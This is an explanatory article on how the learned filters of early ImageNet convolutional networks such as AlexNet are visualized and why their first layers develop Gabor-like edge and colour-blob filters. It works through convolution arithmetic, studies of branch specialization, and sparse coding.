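# Visualizing the learned filters and features of early ImageNet convolutional networks

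## Filters, feature maps and the networks of 2012 and 2013

Feature visualization is the practice of making pictures that show what the parts of a trained neural network respond to. A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers, each of which combines its inputs using adjustable numbers called weights. Training, rather than an engineer, sets the weights by repeatedly changing each one slightly until the network's answers fit many labeled examples. An image-recognition network of the early 2010s had about 60 million weights. Nobody can understand a network by reading a list of its weights, so researchers looked for ways to turn parts of that list into images.

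Much of the early work concerns two convolutional networks that name the main object in a photograph. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton described the network now known as AlexNet and printed the 96 filters of its first layer, which look like striped patches and colored blobs. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus projected the activity of deeper layers back into pixels and used the pictures to find faults in AlexNet's design. Both networks learned from ImageNet, a collection of web photographs that people had sorted into categories. The yearly ImageNet contest used a part of it with about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. The way convolution works determines which parts of these networks can be printed directly.

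### Convolution and feature maps

A filter, or kernel, is a small grid of learned weights. It slides across a larger grid of numbers, which in the first layer is the image itself. At each position the layer multiplies every weight by the pixel under it and adds up the products. If X is the image, K the filter and b a constant that the network learns along with the weights, the output at row i and column j is

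Y[i, j] = b + Σ K[m, n] · X[i + m, j + n],

where the sum runs over all rows m and columns n of the filter, counting from zero.

*Convolutions for Images*, in the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, applies a filter with the rows (0, 1) and (2, 3) to an image with the rows (0, 1, 2), (3, 4, 5) and (6, 7, 8), with b set to zero. With the filter in the top left corner, the output is 0×0 + 1×1 + 2×3 + 3×4 = 19. The other three positions give 25, 37 and 43, so a 3×3 image and a 2×2 filter yield a 2×2 grid of outputs. This operation is technically cross-correlation, since a true convolution first flips the filter vertically and horizontally. The difference doesn't affect what a network can learn, because training would produce the flipped weights instead. The flip reappears in Zeiler and Fergus's method, which applies the filters in reverse.

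A filter with only two weights, (1, −1), can detect edges. It subtracts from each pixel the neighbor on its right. On an image with a vertical black band (value 0) down the middle of a white field (value 1), the output is 1 where white turns to black, −1 where black turns to white, and 0 everywhere else. If the band is horizontal, every output is 0, so the filter detects only vertical edges. A layer can learn such a filter, so nobody has to design it by hand. In an example from the same chapter, a layer starts with random weights and receives only the image and the desired output. After ten rounds of correction, its weights are about (1.04, −0.93).

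A color image has a third dimension because it consists of three grids, or channels, one each for red, green and blue. A filter for it needs three slices of weights. The layer computes a separate sum for each slice and adds the results. Dive into Deep Learning's *Multiple Input and Multiple Output Channels* gives a two-channel example in which the slices contribute 37 and 19, so the output is 56. A filter produces one number at each position regardless of how many slices it has.

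The grid of outputs from one filter is a feature map. A layer with 96 filters produces 96 feature maps, which are the input channels of the next layer. Each filter in that next layer needs one slice for each map it takes in. The word "unit" can mean a whole feature map or a single position in it. Because training adjusts the maps jointly, a single map need not stand for one recognizable thing. Dive into Deep Learning points out that the network's edge detector, for example, may be a particular combination of several maps.

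### Stride, ReLU and max pooling

The stride is the number of pixels a filter moves between neighboring outputs. AlexNet's first layer has a stride of 4, which cuts the number of outputs to about a sixteenth of what a stride of 1 would give. A filter of width k with stride s fits (n − k)/s + 1 times, rounded down, across an image n pixels wide. AlexNet's published input size of 224 pixels and filter width of 11 therefore give 54 positions. But the published network's second layer has 186,624 units, arranged in 256 maps of 27×27, and the pooling step described below reduces a side of 55 to 27 and a side of 54 to 26. An input of 227 pixels gives 55 positions, and Dive into Deep Learning's *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations* uses that figure for the ImageNet version.

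The filter's output then passes through the ReLU (rectified linear unit), the function max(0, x), which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero. In the edge example, it keeps the 1 at the white-to-black edge and sets the −1 at the other edge to zero. The layer would need a second filter, (−1, 1), to detect both edges. Krizhevsky and colleagues chose the ReLU because it made training faster. In their test on a set of small images, a four-layer network with ReLUs reached a 25% training error six times faster than the same network with the older tanh function.

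Max pooling then shrinks the feature maps. A window slides over each map separately and keeps only the largest value inside it. AlexNet's windows are 3×3 and sit two steps apart, so neighbors overlap. A strong response can move by a position or so without changing the output, provided it stays inside the window and remains the largest. This makes the network tolerant of small shifts in the image, as Dive into Deep Learning's *Pooling* explains. However, the output does not record where in the window the maximum was, and working back from a deep layer to the pixels requires that information.

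### AlexNet's eight layers

AlexNet has five convolutional layers and three fully connected layers, in which each unit has a weight for every output of the previous layer. The last column of the table gives the width of the image region that can affect one unit.

| Layer | Filters or units | Size of each filter | Input | Region of the image (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 filters | 11×11×3, stride 4 | the image | 11 |
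| 2 | 256 filters | 5×5×48 | half the maps of layer 1 | 51 |
| 3 | 384 filters | 3×3×256 | all maps of layer 2 | 99 |
| 4 | 384 filters | 3×3×192 | half the maps of layer 3 | 131 |
| 5 | 256 filters | 3×3×192 | half the maps of layer 4 | 163 |
| 6 | 4,096 units | fully connected | all of layer 5 | whole image |
| 7 | 4,096 units | fully connected | all of layer 6 | whole image |
| 8 | 1,000 units | fully connected | all of layer 7 | whole image |

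A ReLU follows each of the first seven layers, and max pooling follows layers 1, 2 and 5. In layers 1 and 2, a normalization step between the ReLU and the pooling divides each output by a quantity that grows with the activity of a few other maps at the same position. Finally, a softmax converts the 1,000 outputs of layer 8 into probabilities, one for each category.

The table shows halves because the network was too large for the memory of one graphics processor (GPU). Krizhevsky and colleagues put half of the filters on each of two GPUs and let the two exchange data only at certain layers. Layers 2, 4 and 5 take input only from the half of the previous layer on the same GPU, while layer 3 takes input from both halves. The filter sizes confirm this. Each filter in layer 2 has 48 slices, half of layer 1's 96 maps, and each filter in layer 4 has 192, half of layer 3's 384. A filter in layer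 3 has a slice for each of layer 2's 256 maps. Zeiler and Fergus mistakenly list the restricted layers as 3, 4 and 5. Their own network fits on a single GPU, so it has no split.

The region of the image that can affect a unit is its receptive field. Its width after a stack of layers with filter widths k₁, k₂, … and strides s₁, s₂, … is

r = 1 + Σ (kᵢ − 1) · s₁ · s₂ · … · sᵢ₋₁,

a formula that Dive into Deep Learning's *Padding, Stride, and Dilation* derives by measuring each filter in pixels of the original image. Pooling windows count as layers too. In AlexNet a unit of layer 1 covers 11 pixels, and neighboring units lie 4 pixels apart. A pooling window three units wide therefore covers 11 + 2×4 = 19 pixels, and the pooled outputs lie 8 pixels apart. A layer-2 filter spans five of them, which makes 19 + 4×8 = 51. After the last pooling step the formula gives 195 pixels, the value that Araujo,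 Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, list for a later variant of AlexNet.

These widths are upper limits. Pixels near the center of the field reach the unit by more paths than pixels at the edge, so they influence it more. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2016) found that this influence falls off from the center like a Gaussian, and that the region with a noticeable effect fills only a fraction of the theoretical field.

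The usual score for such a network is its top-5 error, the share of images whose correct label is not among the model's five most probable labels. A single AlexNet has a top-5 error of 18.2% on the validation images of the 2012 contest. The winning contest entry achieved the better-known 15.3% by averaging the predictions of seven networks, so 18.2% is the fairer baseline for judging a change to one network's design.

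### Why only the first layer can be read directly

A first-layer filter in AlexNet is an 11×11 grid with three slices, one each for the red, green and blue channels of the image, so it can be shown as a very small color picture. Since weights can be negative but color values cannot, displaying the filter requires shifting and rescaling its weights, for instance so that zero appears as middle gray. Dive into Deep Learning contrasts the size of these filters with that of the 5×5 filters in LeNet, an earlier convolutional network, which are too small to make out by eye.

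A picture of a first-layer filter is also, up to brightness and contrast, a picture of the image patch that activates the filter most. The layer multiplies weights by pixel values and adds the products. Among all patches with the same sum of squared pixel values, the result is largest for the patch proportional to the filter. AlexNet's pixel values can be negative, as the weights can, because Krizhevsky and colleagues subtracted the training-set average from each image.

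Second-layer filters cannot be shown directly as color images, because each has 48 slices and a color image has only three channels. Each slice holds the weights for one of the first layer's feature maps. One could print every slice as a separate 5×5 gray square, but the layer would need 12,288 of them. A bright spot in a square would mean only that a strong response from one first-layer filter at that position raises the output.

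A deeper filter has no single pattern of pixels that represents it as a first-layer filter does, because of the ReLU and max pooling between layers. Without them, two convolutions in a row would be equivalent to one larger convolution, so anyone could merge a second-layer filter with the first-layer filters beneath it and print the result as one bigger color picture. The ReLU alone is enough to prevent this. Suppose that a second-layer unit adds the outputs of the two edge filters (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Merging the weights gives (0, 0), a blank picture, but the unit responds to every vertical edge, whichever side is darker, because the ReLU sets negative outputs to zero before the addition. Max pooling complicates things further, since the position that supplies the maximum changes from one photograph to the next. A deeper filter may therefore respond strongly to patches that look quite different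 from one another.

AlexNet's first-layer filters contain 34,848 of the network's roughly 60 million weights, and they are the only weights that people can interpret by viewing them directly as images. Visualizing deeper features requires more than the filter's own weights, such as the unit's response to a particular photograph.

According to Zeiler and Fergus, researchers already commonly visualized features to gain intuition about a network, but mostly only in the first layer. Visualizing their own first layer during training also showed them that a few filters dominated the rest, so they scaled down any filter whose root-mean-square weight exceeded 0.1. They cited few earlier methods for higher layers. In 2009, Erhan and colleagues adjusted an input image step by step until it strongly excited a chosen unit. This produces one preferred image but doesn't show how far the image can change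 before the response fades. In 2010, Le and colleagues tried to show this by measuring how the response curves away from its peak. Zeiler and Fergus argued that in higher layers, the range of images that excite a unit is too complicated for a quadratic approximation around a single best image.

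## The 96 first-layer kernels in the AlexNet paper

Krizhevsky and colleagues printed AlexNet's first-layer filters as a grid of 96 small color squares, in six rows of sixteen. The grid shows all 11×11×3×96 = 34,848 of the layer's weights, about 0.06% of the network's total. Many squares show parallel stripes in black, white and gray. Others show soft patches of color, often two contrasting colors side by side. The paper describes them as filters selective for frequency (how tightly the stripes are packed) and orientation (the stripes' angle), together with colored blobs. An 11-pixel filter can fit at most five and a half pairs of dark and light stripes, since each pair needs two pixels.

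The first layer accounts for a larger share of the network's computation than of its weights because it applies every filter at 55×55 = 3,025 positions. This takes about 105 million multiplications per image, roughly a seventh of the network's total.

### From weights to colors

The AlexNet paper does not give the formula that turned weights into colors, but the software that followed it does. Google (2014) released a plotting script with cuda-convnet2, the successor to the code that trained AlexNet. The script finds the smallest weight in the whole layer, subtracts it from every weight, and divides by the largest result:

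p = (w − w_min) / (w_max − w_min).

Every p lies between 0 and 1, and the three values at each grid position set the red, green and blue of one small square. If the weights run from −0.2 to 0.3, a weight of zero becomes 0.4, a little darker than middle gray. Equal weights in all three slices give a shade of gray, while high red and green weights with a low blue weight give yellow.

All 96 filters share one scale, so a filter with small weights looks faint next to one with large weights. The script has an option that first gives each filter a mean of zero and the same spread. This makes stripes in weak filters easier to see, but it makes a filter full of small random weights look as vivid as a strongly patterned one. It would also hide the kind of imbalance Zeiler and Fergus noticed in the first layer of their own network, where a few filters dominated the rest.

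Caffe's *filter visualization*, a notebook from another early neural-network library, applies the same rescaling to a close copy of AlexNet. That copy stores its color slices in the order blue, green, red, but the notebook displays them as red, green, blue. This swaps red and blue, so an orange blob looks bluish.

Neither program draws the constant b that the layer adds to each sum. A filter with a strongly negative b gives an output above zero only when the patch matches it closely, while one with a positive b gives some output even for a blank patch. Two filters with different values of b could look identical in the picture.

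### How one edge filter responds

Many of the striped filters resemble a Gabor function, a sinusoidal grating multiplied by a Gaussian window, so that the stripes fade toward the edges of the square. A simplified version with whole numbers makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Suppose that all eleven rows of a filter, in all three slices, contain the weights

0, 1, 0, −1, −2, 0, 2, 1, 0, −1, 0.

As a picture, this filter has a dark stripe just left of the center, a bright stripe just right of it, and a fainter stripe on each side. Suppose also that dark pixels are −1, bright pixels are 1, and b is 0.

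For a patch that is dark (−1) in columns 1 to 6 and bright (1) in columns 7 to 11, the weights under the dark part of each row add up to −2, and multiplying by −1 gives 2. The weights under the bright part add up to 2. Each row therefore contributes 4, and the 33 rows in the three slices bring the total to 132. The table compares this total with those for other patches, and its last column is for a second filter with every sign reversed.

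| Patch | Sum | Output after ReLU | Output of the reversed filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark on the left, bright from column 7 | 132 | 132 | 0 |
| The same edge, one column farther right | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same edge, two columns farther right | −66 | 0 | 66 |
| Bright on the left, dark from column 7 | −132 | 0 | 132 |
| Horizontal edge | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flat patch of any brightness | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The flat patch gives zero because the weights in each row add up to zero. A horizontal edge gives zero for the same reason, since every row of the patch is uniform.

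The shifted edge matters more in AlexNet than in a network that applies its filters at every pixel, because AlexNet's filters move four pixels at a time. An edge can therefore fall in any of four alignments with the grid of positions. If the bright side begins in column 8 at one position, the sum there is 0. At the next position to the right, the same edge begins in column 4, and the sum is −66. All other positions cover a flat patch, so after the ReLU this filter gives no output for the edge anywhere. It detects two of the four alignments and misses the other two, which the reversed filter detects at half strength.

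*An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes such pairs in a deeper image-recognition network that Google introduced in 2014. It reports that almost every Gabor filter in that network has a partner whose weights are the negative of its own, and that the same is true of other vision models. A single Gabor filter detects edges only at some offsets, and its partner detects them at the offsets the first one misses.

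The simplified filter also cannot distinguish colors whose red, green and blue values have the same sum, because its three slices are identical. For an edge with red on the left, coded (1, −1, 0), and green on the right, coded (−1, 1, 0), the red slice contributes −44 and the green slice 44. The total is zero, although a person would easily see the edge.

A color blob filter, by contrast, responds to a uniform area as long as the area has the right color. Suppose a filter has the weight 1 everywhere in its red slice, 0 in its green slice and −1 in its blue slice. A flat gray patch gives 0, but a flat orange patch, coded (1, 0, −1), gives 121 + 121 = 242. Many of AlexNet's color filters combine the two designs. They have one color on one side and a contrasting color on the other, so they respond to borders between colors.

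### The split between the two GPUs

In the printed grid, the top three rows of filters come from one GPU and the bottom three from the other. The 48 filters on the first GPU are largely color-agnostic, and nearly all of them are black-and-white stripes. The 48 on the second are largely color-specific. Krizhevsky and colleagues reported that this division appeared in every training run, whatever the random starting weights, although which GPU learned the color filters varied.

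Nobody designed the network to put striped filters on one GPU and color filters on the other. Both halves of the first layer receive the same full-color image, have the same number of filters and start from random weights. But each half of layer 2 takes input only from its own GPU, so no unit there can combine filters from both GPUs.

The hardware matters only because it led to this restriction on the weights. Caffe's copy of AlexNet keeps second-layer filters with 48 slices even when it runs on a single processor. *Dive into Deep Learning* drops the division from its modern version of the network.

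The AlexNet paper supports the division by color with one picture and a statement about the other runs. It doesn't give the number of runs or measure how colorful each filter is. The picture makes this hard to doubt for that one network, but the evidence doesn't show whether the division depends on details of AlexNet or of ImageNet.

### The same split in other networks

Voss, Goh and colleagues took up that question in *Branch Specialization* (2021), part of a wider study of how units in image networks connect. They define a branch as a sequence of layers that temporarily has no access to information in a parallel sequence. AlexNet's first two layers form two such branches. Branch specialization occurs when features of one type gather in one branch, whereas in an ordinary layer a feature is equally likely to occupy any position.

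Voss and colleagues found that the black-and-white and color branches reappeared consistently when they retrained AlexNet. The same division appeared in other architectures when they split the first few layers in two, even when they trained those models on Places, a collection of photographs labeled by type of scene, instead of ImageNet. They also generated images that strongly excite units in AlexNet's second layer, which showed that the division extends to that layer. They don't report the number of runs or any measurements of color, but the results across architectures and datasets rule out one network's design or ImageNet's object categories as the cause of the split.

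They then asked whether dividing a layer into branches creates this organization or reveals one that ordinary networks already have. The same kinds of filter form in networks without branches. Perhaps color filters and black-and-white filters mostly connect to different second-layer units in those networks too, and dividing the layer just separates these existing groups.

To check, they analyzed the weights between the first two convolutional layers of InceptionV1, the network in which Olah and colleagues found the paired filters. These layers have no branches. The second one uses 1×1 filters, so a single weight connects each pair of units, and the weights form a matrix W. Voss and colleagues took the absolute value of every weight, because they wanted to know how strongly two units connect, whether the connection excites or inhibits. A singular value decomposition then writes the matrix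 as a sum of simple patterns, ordered from the strongest to the weakest:

|W| = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each vector u contains one number for every first-layer unit, and each vector v one number for every second-layer unit. Units in the same layer with similar numbers tend to connect to the same units in the other layer.

The strongest pattern separated color units from black-and-white ones, and the second strongest appeared to separate units by frequency. Both patterns held in versions of InceptionV1 trained on ImageNet and on Places. Voss and colleagues identified the patterns by looking at which units received high and low values. They put question marks after both labels in their plots, and the frequency label is the less certain of the two.

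If frequency really is the next line of division, then a network with more than two branches should also sort its filters by frequency. Voss and colleagues built a small ImageNet model to see. Its first layer had four branches, and the rest of it roughly followed InceptionV1. The branches came out as follows:

- high-frequency, black-and-white
- middle-frequency, mostly black-and-white
- middle-frequency, color
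- low-frequency, color

This result is more convincing than a pattern noticed after the fact, because the analysis of the undivided network had suggested it in advance. But it comes from one small model, and Voss and colleagues say only that their prediction "seems like it may be true."

Specialization is harder to find deeper in AlexNet. Layers 4 and 5 are also split, but Voss and colleagues found perhaps dozens of small clusters of units there, each confined to one half, and were not confident that these were more than noise. InceptionV1 gave clearer examples. Most of its layers have four parallel branches, and the branch with 5×5 filters is small. In one early layer, all nine units that distinguish black-and-white from color lie in this branch, which has 32 of the layer's 256 units. In the next layer, the 5×5 branch has 96 of 480 units and contains all 30 units related to curves. Voss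 and colleagues put the probability of these arrangements arising by chance below one in 10⁸ and one in 10²⁰, respectively.

Those probabilities are only rough, because people sorted the units into families by eye and the article presents the most striking families. Even with a generous allowance for selection, chance would be an unlikely explanation for the curve result. Filter size is a more serious concern. The 5×5 branch differs from its neighbors in filter size as well as in isolation, and larger filters may simply suit curves. Voss and colleagues answer that the two layers are adjacent and contain similar features, so if filter size alone were responsible, both 5×5 branches should attract curves and color detectors. Instead, the color detectors are in one 5×5 branch and the curves are in the other.

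Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, extended the search to five later layers of the same network. Because single units in these layers often respond to several unrelated things, Bozoukov trained sparse autoencoders, small additional networks that describe a layer's activity using a few active features from a large set. In four of the five layers, the 5×5 branch was associated with animals, such as animals facing left or right, or particular dog breeds. In one layer, 5×5 units supplied about 40% to 60% of the strength of animal-part features, while color features drew heavily on the 1×1 branch.

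These findings suggest that specialization is also common in the deeper layers. However, Bozoukov relies on selected examples rather than a full inventory, and did not retrain the network with different branches. The objection about filter size is stronger here than for the curve detectors, because the animal features keep appearing in branches with the same filter size.

### Why branches might specialize

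Voss and colleagues suggest that a feedback loop during training causes the split. Training pushes the first part of a branch toward features that the second part can use, and the second part toward features that it can build from the first part's output. In AlexNet, one half might by chance begin with slightly better color filters. The second-layer units above it could then form color features more easily, which would lead training to produce more color filters below them. Voss and colleagues present this explanation as an intuition, and none of their experiments interrupts the loop to see whether specialization stops.

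The workshop paper *What Matters in Branch Specialization?* (2021) describes a more controlled test on a much simpler problem. The researchers trained small two-branch networks on 32×32 images of Gabor patterns to predict two properties of each pattern, such as its angle and average color. After training, they set one branch's output to zero and measured how much the errors grew.

The first experiment used two different branches, one convolutional and one fully connected. The convolutional branch was expected to suit the angle task, which may require edge detection, and the fully connected branch to suit the color task, which only requires an average. The tasks divided this way in all ten training runs. On the angle task, the intact network had a mean squared error of 0.0074. The error was the same with only the convolutional branch active, but rose to 0.3367 with only the fully connected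 branch, the same as with both branches switched off. Changing the relative importance of the two tasks did not change which branch handled each task.

A second experiment is closer to AlexNet, whose two halves have the same design. The researchers trained a network with two identical convolutional branches to predict the angle and size of the pattern. Over five runs, the branches still specialized, though not always completely. The error on the angle task was 0.0079 for the intact network, 0.0498 for one branch alone, and 0.2724 for the other alone. So branches can specialize without having different designs or different numbers of weights.

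The training schedule affected whether the branches specialized. When training alternated between the angle and size tasks after every pass through the training images, the branches specialized as before, but when it switched after every ten passes, both branches contributed to both tasks. The intact network's error on the angle task also rose from 0.0065 to 0.0835, so the sharing may partly reflect poorer learning.

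These experiments show that identical branches can specialize and that training conditions affect how much they specialize. The experiments don't directly test the feedback loop, because the researchers never varied the connection between the early and late parts of a branch. The networks were also trained on two separate tasks, while AlexNet was trained only to name the main object.

Brokman and Gilboa (2022), in *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition*, offer a different account, based on how training corrects the weights. They consider identical branches v₁, v₂, … whose outputs are added to give the network's answer f. Training changes each weight according to the derivative of the loss L, which measures the network's error. For a weight w in branch k, that derivative has two factors:

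∂L/∂w = (∂vₖ/∂w)ᵀ · (dL/df).

The factor dL/df depends on the error of the whole network and is the same for every branch, while ∂vₖ/∂w depends only on branch k. Once the branches together give the right answer for an example, dL/df is zero and no branch changes in response to it. So if one branch already handles the example, the gradient doesn't push the others to learn the same thing.

Brokman and Gilboa tested this setting with 16 identical branches on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Some branches became important for particular categories, while others contributed almost nothing. Branches also specialized within categories. For horses and deer, one branch had its highest confidence on close-ups of the head and another on pictures of the whole body. Their mathematical argument rests on several assumptions, and they call its central claim about stability a conjecture.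 AlexNet also differs from their setting because its halves connect in layer 3, with several more layers before the output.

Their account helps explain why the two halves would avoid duplicating each other, but it does not predict that they would divide by color. The analysis of InceptionV1 is the best evidence on that point because it shows that color and black-and-white units tend to connect to different units even in an undivided network. Why a first layer forms both kinds of filter is a separate question about the statistics of photographs.

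### Nearest neighbors in the last hidden layer

Krizhevsky and colleagues also examined the other end of the network. Layer 7, the last one before the category scores, has 4,096 units, so it turns every image into a list of 4,096 numbers. The distance between two images with lists a and b is the ordinary Euclidean distance,

d(a, b) = √((a₁ − b₁)² + (a₂ − b₂)² + … + (a₄₀₉₆ − b₄₀₉₆)²).

A figure in "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks" shows five test images from the 2010 ImageNet contest, each followed in its row by the six training images with the closest feature vectors in the network's last hidden layer. These neighbors mostly show the same kind of object as the test image, but their pixels are generally not close to its pixels. For example, the retrieved dogs and elephants appear in a variety of poses.

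Comparing raw pixels would give very different results. Shifting a photograph of a zebra by the width of one stripe turns many black pixels white and many white ones black, so the two images' pixel values differ greatly even though both show the same zebra. The first-layer filters are still sensitive to such shifts, as the edge example shows, but by layer 7 differences in position and pose have much less effect.

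Some of this grouping follows from how the network is trained. Layer 8 computes each category's score as a weighted sum of the 4,096 numbers, so training favors lists from which such a sum can pick out a category. Images of elephants are therefore likely to end up near one another. The variety of poses is more informative because it shows that the network is not simply matching outlines. But five test images are a small sample, even with the further examples in the paper's supplement, and the figure includes no comparison with another method.

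The neighbors also give little indication of which features produced the match. Two photographs of elephants may be neighbors because of the trunk, the gray skin or the grassland in the background. To find out, someone would have to change one of these while keeping the rest of the image the same.

### How later layers use a filter, and how much it matters

The printed filters show which patterns the first layer detects, but finding out how the rest of the network uses the results requires following the weights into later layers. Olah and colleagues did this in InceptionV1 and found second-layer units that combine several Gabor filters of similar orientation, including pairs with opposite signs. Such a unit detects an edge regardless of which side is dark or exactly where the edge lies. In the third layer, other units combine Gabor filters into detectors for lines, corners and tiny curves.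 The same Gabor filter can contribute to all of these.

Some units a few layers into InceptionV1 respond to the absence of color, which can help identify black-and-white photographs. Almost all of the large weights leading into one of these units are negative, so evidence of any color reduces its output. Early color detectors therefore help the network recognize images without color, a use that a picture of a color blob doesn't show.

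The picture is also a poor guide to a filter's importance. A filter with high contrast has large weights, but the next layer can compensate with small ones. In a network without AlexNet's normalization step, one could double a filter's weights and its constant b, then halve every weight that later multiplies its output. The filter would look twice as strong when printed on the same scale, but the network would produce exactly the same results. A faint filter may matter a great deal if later layers give its output large weights. The number of similar filters is not a reliable guide either, because a network with twenty striped filters at nearly the same angle might still work well without one of them.

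Measuring importance requires changing the filters and seeing how the network's accuracy responds. *Exploiting Linear Structure Within Convolutional Networks for Efficient Evaluation* (2014) reports one such experiment, done to make a network faster. The network resembled AlexNet and had 96 first-layer filters, each 7×7 pixels. The researchers replaced every filter with an approximation that used a single color direction, a fixed mixture of red, green and blue, and let groups of filters share the same direction. The only setting was the number of directions. Lowering it could cut the layer's arithmetic to between a half and a third of the original, but the network's performance began to degrade.

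The network therefore depended on some of the variety in its color filters, though a limited set of mixtures could replace the original colors. The experiment changed all 96 filters together, so it does not show which ones matter most. Ranking them would require removing them one at a time, and even then the results could mislead where two filters do the same job.

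## Why first layers learn oriented edges and color blobs

AlexNet was trained only to label images correctly, yet its first layer learned filters for edges and colors. Researchers had already found very similar filters in recordings from the visual cortex of cats and monkeys, and in algorithms that learned from unlabeled photographs. All of these systems take in natural scenes, whose statistics explain much of the filters' form, though how a network learns also affects it.

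### The Gabor function

In the formula for a two-dimensional Gabor function, the first factor is the Gaussian window and the second is the grating:

g(x, y) = exp(−(u² + γ²v²) / 2σ²) · cos(2πu/λ + φ).

Here x and y are distances from the filter's center, while u = x cos θ + y sin θ and v = −x sin θ + y cos θ are the same distances after a rotation by the angle θ. The stripes run along v. Five parameters control the pattern:

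- θ sets the angle of the stripes.
- λ is the wavelength, the width in pixels of one dark and one light stripe together.
- φ is the phase, which shifts the stripes within the window.
- σ is the width of the window.
- γ is the aspect ratio. A value below 1 stretches the window along the stripes.

A phase of 0 puts a bright stripe at the center, so the filter detects lines. A phase of −90° puts the border between a dark and a bright stripe there, which gives an edge filter like the simplified one in the previous section. Adding 180° to the phase reverses the sign of every value in the filter. If λ is much larger than σ, the cosine hardly changes inside the window and the filter becomes a plain blob. *Do Generalized-Gamma Scale Mixtures of Normals Fit Large Image Datasets?* (2025) uses Gabor filters with an aspect ratio of 0.5 and two to four oscillations per window, based on measurements from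 early visual cortex.

*Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness* (2019) reports that networks whose early layers can learn only patterns of this form reached close to standard accuracy on several datasets. In the AlexNet version, the restricted layer learned blobs, edges and bars of various sizes, much like the filters in the original AlexNet.

### Simple cells in the visual cortex

In the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) of cats while showing the animals spots and bars of light. Some neurons, which they later named simple cells, fired when a bar or edge at a particular angle appeared in one small part of the visual field. In 1980 Marčelja proposed Gabor functions as a mathematical description of these responses. Daugman extended the description to two dimensions in 1985 and showed that such filters achieve the best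 possible compromise between locating a pattern and measuring its frequency and angle. In 1987 Jones and Palmer found that the description closely fit the responses of simple cells in cats.

A good fit doesn't explain why the cells have this form. One proposal, which goes back to Horace Barlow, is that the visual system evolved to encode natural scenes efficiently. *Diversity priors for learning early visual features* notes that any one stimulus activates only a small fraction of simple cells, which also fits this idea.

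### Sparse coding and independent component analysis

Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, turned this proposal into a learning algorithm. They described each image patch I as a weighted sum of patterns φᵢ, with a coefficient aᵢ for the amount of each pattern in the patch. The algorithm minimizes

E = Σ [I(x, y) − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ(x, y)]² + β Σᵢ S(aᵢ/s),

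where the first sum runs over all pixels, and β and s are constants. The first term measures how badly the patterns reconstruct the patch. The second penalizes activity that is spread over many coefficients. With S(x) = |x| and β and s set to 1, for example, a single coefficient of 1 costs 1, while two coefficients of 0.71 have about the same sum of squares but cost 1.42. Olshausen and Field also tried log(1 + x²) and −exp(−x²), with similar results.

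The algorithm alternates between finding the coefficients that minimize the objective function for each patch and adjusting the patterns slightly to reduce the remaining error, averaged over many patches. Olshausen and Field trained 192 patterns on 16×16 patches from ten photographs of landscapes in the American northwest, using about 400,000 patches and no labels. Nearly all the patterns became localized, oriented and selective for a particular scale.

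The filters the algorithm learns depend on its input. When Olshausen and Field trained it on artificial images made of a few isolated pixels, it learned single pixels. Images made of a few gratings produced gratings that filled the patch, and images made of a few Gabor functions produced Gabor functions. The edge filters therefore probably reflect structure in the photographs.

Independent component analysis (ICA) finds similar filters with a different objective. As Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025), in *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, present it, the method looks for the filter w of length 1 that maximizes the average of

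G(w · x)

over many patches x, where G measures how far the responses depart from a Gaussian distribution. The patches first go through whitening, a transformation that removes the correlations between pixels and gives every direction the same variance. One choice is G(s) = s⁴ − 3, whose average is the excess kurtosis. It is zero for a Gaussian distribution and high when most responses are close to zero and a few are very large.

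An edge filter's responses to photographs have this kind of distribution. Most patches show fairly smooth surfaces, which produce almost no response, but an edge in the right place produces a strong one. *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning* (2020) reports that Bell and Sejnowski applied ICA to natural scenes in 1997 and obtained filters selective for orientation and position.

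### Correlated pixels, sparse edges and opposing colors

Neighboring pixels usually show the same surface, so their values are similar. *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?* (Chowers and Weiss, 2022) reports that the correlation was still above 0.5 at a distance of 10 pixels in the photographs measured. The first layer of a trained network reduced it to about 0.2, while random filters left it almost unchanged.

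Learning edge filters requires more than the correlations between pairs of pixels. Principal component analysis uses only these correlations to find the patterns along which patches vary most. For photographs, these patterns are waves that fill the whole patch. Olshausen and Field got identical-looking waves from noise with the same mix of frequencies as photographs but with random phases, and therefore no edges. An edge appears where waves of many frequencies line up at one place, and pairwise correlations do not depend on this alignment. Sparse coding and ICA are sensitive to the alignment, which is why their filters are localized.

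First-layer filters separate color from brightness because this avoids encoding the same information twice. The red, green and blue values of a pixel are strongly correlated, since a shadow or a change in lighting affects all three together. Suppose each channel has a variance of 1 and every pair has a correlation of 0.9. The brightness signal (R + G + B)/√3 then has a variance of 1 + 2×0.9 = 2.8, while the color difference (R − G)/√2 has a variance of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. These two signals are uncorrelated, and brightness has 28 times the variance of the color difference.

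Ruderman and colleagues found in 1998 that removing the correlations between color channels in photographs gives roughly one gray channel, one red–green channel and one blue–yellow channel. In *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images*, Torralba and Weiss (2026) trained small convolutional networks on color images and found that each filter responded to only one of these three channels.

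Learned codes for natural color scenes also contain patterns similar to AlexNet's color blobs. *A distributed code for color in natural scenes* sorts almost all of its 294 learned patterns into patches of uniform color, edges between opposing colors, and black-and-white edges.

### How edge filters form without a sparsity objective

Nothing in AlexNet's training rewards sparse or independent responses, so sparse coding and ICA don't directly explain its filters. Ricci and colleagues looked for a link to these methods by tracking the first layers of AlexNet and two other networks during training. The excess kurtosis of the filters' responses began near zero and rose sharply between about 1,000 and 10,000 training steps. Recognizable Gabor filters formed in AlexNet during the same period, and the rest of training sharpened them.

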